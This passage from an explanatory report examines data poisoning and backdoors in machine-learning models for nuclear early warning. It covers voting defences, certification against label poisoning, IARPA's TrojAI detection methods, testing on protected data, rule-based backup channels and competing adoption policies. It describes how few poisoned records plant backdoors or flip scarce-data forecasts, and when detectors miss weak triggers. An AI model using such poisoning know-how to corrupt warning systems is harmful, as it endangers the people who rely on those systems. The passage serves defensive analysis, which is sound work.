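The main drawback of splitting training data among several voting models is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5 per cent of the time, three voting models 35.9 per cent, and nine voting models 23.6 per cent. A backdoor planted with 32 poisoned images worked 23 per cent of the time against 16 voting models and 70 per cent of the time against a single model. With 384 poisoned images, it worked more than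 97 per cent of the time against either.

### Voting with only 40 cases

The loss of accuracy would be far worse for a forecast based on the invented record of 40 mobilisations, two of which ended in attack. If the record were divided among 11 models, each would get only three or four mobilisations. At least nine models would have no example of an attack and would learn that mobilisations always end peacefully. The system would be hard to tamper with, but it would never issue a warning, because the vote would be at least 9 to 2 against one whatever the adversary was doing.

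It would not even stop the earlier attack that added six false episodes ending in war. If each false record went to a different model, six of the 11 models would have an example of an attack and might start to predict one. With only three models, each would have 13 or 14 mobilisations, but at most two of the models would have an example of a real attack. A correct warning could then get at most two of the three votes, and one false record could overturn it.

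Research has found similar problems when data is scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied models that learn from linked records, few of which have labels. Dividing the labels into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20 per cent, and an improved method generally restored it to 70 to 80 per cent. But if an attacker could change both the labels and the links, the researchers could use only about ten parts and had hardly any usable guarantee against even one false label or link.

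Developers may not need to divide the data so finely. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model could withstand instead of assuming that one would be enough to corrupt it. On a standard image collection, ten models were guaranteed to withstand up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels than 1,000 models, by the median result. The guarantee covers only changes to labels, and ten parts would still be too many for a record containing two attacks.

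Dividing the data by period or source might suit a military archive better. Wang and Feizi mention a version that trains each model on data from a different period, so an attacker with brief access can corrupt only a few models. If developers divided the data by supplier, a dishonest contractor could corrupt only one model, however many records it supplied. But each model would then depend on one supplier's view of events and would probably be less accurate.

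### Searching a trained model for backdoors

Armed forces often receive a finished model without the data behind it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in such a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when there are known clean and backdoored models to compare against. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially for larger models.

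In one round on language models, where the triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time, the four leading detectors distinguished backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely and fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. But in a separate test on question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference.

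Weak backdoors are useful mainly to attackers who can try them many times. A government hoping to hide a first strike would want a trigger that worked on the first attempt, and these detectors find that kind best. Even so, Reese and colleagues consider the security of today's large language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search. Detectors designed for one kind of model also often fail on another, so success with language models would not prove that a detector works on infrared recordings.

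Clean models can also set off the detectors. A model may accidentally learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can sometimes exploit like a planted trigger. A developer would want to find such a weakness even if nobody planted it, but frequent false alarms could make people ignore the detectors.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. One TrojAI method reduced the success rate of triggers in image classifiers to 7 per cent while keeping accuracy on ordinary images at 96 per cent, but Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. Searching for triggers also cannot help when a forecast's hazard rate is simply too high, because there is no trigger to find.

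### Tests on protected data

Research teams submitted detectors to TrojAI's organisers, who tested them on models kept secret from the teams. The secrecy mattered because many detectors had adapted too closely to the examples used to develop them.

A military developer could similarly test a warning model on recordings that its data suppliers cannot see or change. Such a test would have exposed the poisoned radar classifier described earlier, which was less accurate on clean images than on images with the same hidden alterations. Like any accuracy test, this test would probably miss a backdoor. Staged exercises could also mislead the testers, because new test recordings would show the same forces.

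Small archives make such a test much less useful. If developers set aside 10 of the 40 mobilisations at random, the test would have a 56 per cent chance of containing neither of the two attacks. In that case, a model that never predicted an attack would get a perfect score.

### A warning channel that does not learn

Rule-based programs reportedly still provide American missile warning. If they kept running alongside a learned model, officers would have one source of warning that data poisoning could not affect. How much this would help depends on how the two systems work together.

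| Arrangement | If poison makes the model miss a launch | If poison makes the model invent a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel can raise an alarm | The rules can still raise one | Officers receive a false alarm |
| Both channels must agree | Officers receive no alarm | The rules can prevent a false alarm |
| Only the rules can raise an alarm, and the model adds a comment | The alarm reaches officers with a misleading comment | Officers receive no alarm |

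The third arrangement is the safest against poisoning, but it loses much of the benefit of learning, because the model could not warn of a launch that the rules had missed. Saltini notes that written rules perform poorly in unpredictable situations. The separation would disappear if engineers adjusted the rules to agree with the model.

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that looks for evidence that an alarm is false. This would fit the third arrangement. It would give a frightened leader a reason to wait, as Petrov's doubts did. But there are few past false alarms to learn from, and a poisoned version could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. Officers would therefore need to see the original alarm whatever the algorithm's output.

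A separate channel would not protect officers from a poisoned forecast that made them expect an attack. Commanders could keep forecasts away from the officers who assess alarms, but officers who knew nothing about the international situation would lose one of their best reasons to doubt an alarm in peacetime. As a compromise, commanders could give them the intelligence reports but not the model's probability.

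### Lower-risk uses and slower decisions

In February 2025, 30 officials and specialists discussed where AI might be acceptable in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a consensus that using AI for maintenance and force management carried little risk. The participants thought AI was most useful where the stakes were low, real data and clear measures of success existed, and people could check the results. If a poisoned model classified a failing pump as sound, a routine inspection could reveal the mistake.

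Using machine learning to route communications is less clearly safe. A poisoned model might choose a broken link when the president needed to send an order, which would undermine the requirement that crews can always carry out a launch. Sending the order by several routes, at least one chosen by written rules, would reduce that risk. Confining machine learning to approved tasks may also be hard. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI could enter core nuclear systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it, so a government would need to track where it was used.

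Checks also take time, and officials needed almost six minutes to reject the false alarm of 1979. Workshop participants noted that leaders can gain time without AI. A president could, for instance, decide in advance not to launch until warheads had landed, relying on submarines at sea to retaliate. A country without such submarines would take a much greater risk by waiting.

Waiting is usually less dangerous when the warning is only a forecast, because no missile is in the air. If the forecast changes suddenly, analysts could recalculate it several times before acting, leaving out a different source each time. If all six false attacks in the mobilisation record came from one source, omitting it would restore the original forecast. A true warning might also depend on a single source, so analysts would still have to investigate that source before accepting or dismissing the warning.

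### Three positions on adoption

Saltini wants all nine nuclear-armed states to adopt a moratorium on putting neural networks into critical nuclear command systems. The five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would start the discussions. Saltini argues that nobody can trace how a neural network reaches its answer, that there is too little real data to train one, and that a single altered record could compromise it. The moratorium would last until states agreed robust criteria for using these models, or until the models became much easier to interpret and more reliable.

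Saltini cites as a precedent the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which encouraged the development of other methods and helped lead to American support for a test-ban treaty. One objection is that other countries can detect a nuclear explosion but cannot inspect the software in a command centre. Saltini hopes the pause would give states time to discuss verification. A state would also benefit from keeping the promise even if its rivals cheated, because it would have no model for them to poison.

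The Federation of American Scientists recommends judging proposals to use AI case by case. It would put launch authority and other highly sensitive functions off limits, and require explicit guidelines and measures for the rest. Before adopting AI, officials would have to compare it with simpler technology or a change in doctrine. Supporters of this approach can accept AI for maintenance while rejecting it for attack assessment. The approach's weakness is that the measures it requires do not yet exist.

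Supporters of wider adoption include Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters argues that the Pentagon should use AI to estimate how adversaries would react to American strikes, because nuclear strategy depends on anticipating their response. In one example, a model gives a 68 per cent chance that China would answer a conventional strike on a naval base with large conventional attacks, and a 2 per cent chance that it would use a nuclear weapon against Hawaii. Commanders would treat the estimate as one input, and people would still make every decision. Peters concludes that if models can predict such reactions better than people, "it's irresponsible not to use them".

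Other supporters, such as Major General Neuman, worry more about falling behind rivals. Another argument is that existing systems also fail, as the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 showed, so it is fair to compare AI with actual warning systems instead of perfect ones. But those failures do not show that a learned model would fail less often, and poisoning would add a way to fail that written rules do not have.

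All three positions leave the decision to launch with people, and they differ most over advice and forecasts. Peters would use AI to predict an adversary's behaviour, which the Federation's workshop listed among the risky uses. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can measure the accuracy of such predictions. Analysts would need roughly 400 comparable crises to reliably tell a 2 per cent risk of nuclear use from a 4 per cent risk. Peters could fairly reply that human planners have no such record either, and still have to judge.

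### What a reliability standard could measure

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed process or measures for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in nuclear command. The workshop was unclassified, so classified guidance could exist. A public standard could start with error rates, but some would take a very long time to establish.

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. They would need about 3,000 launches without a miss to show that a model misses fewer than one launch in 1,000. Suppose the standard also allowed one false alarm a century, and satellites recorded a million harmless heat sources a year. The testers would then need 300 million recordings of harmless sources without a false alarm, which is 300 years of data.

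Using two sensors makes this easier only if testers can assume that the sensors err independently, which shared training data might make untrue. The pair would meet the same standard if the satellite model raised a false alarm for one heat source in 100,000 and radar wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of those alarms. Testers could check the satellite model in about four months. But it would produce only ten false alarms a year, so they would need 300 years to collect the 3,000 required to test how radar responds to them. They could test the radar much sooner on other harmless objects, but the result would apply to the satellite model's false alarms only if the errors were independent.

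Resistance to poisoning is easier to test when real cases are scarce. A standard could require that no single record or source can push a forecast across a threshold for action. The mobilisation forecast would fail, because relabelling one attack takes the weekly risk below the level at which the government would send its submarines to sea. An image classifier trained on many thousands of recordings might pass, and voting could be used to prove it.

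Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body attack AI systems before they enter critical service. For a nuclear system, such a team could poison a copy of the training data and measure how much of it the developers found. It could then introduce the resulting errors into a command exercise and count how many the officers caught in the time available. Running the same exercise with the existing rule-based system would show whether the learned model was an improvement.
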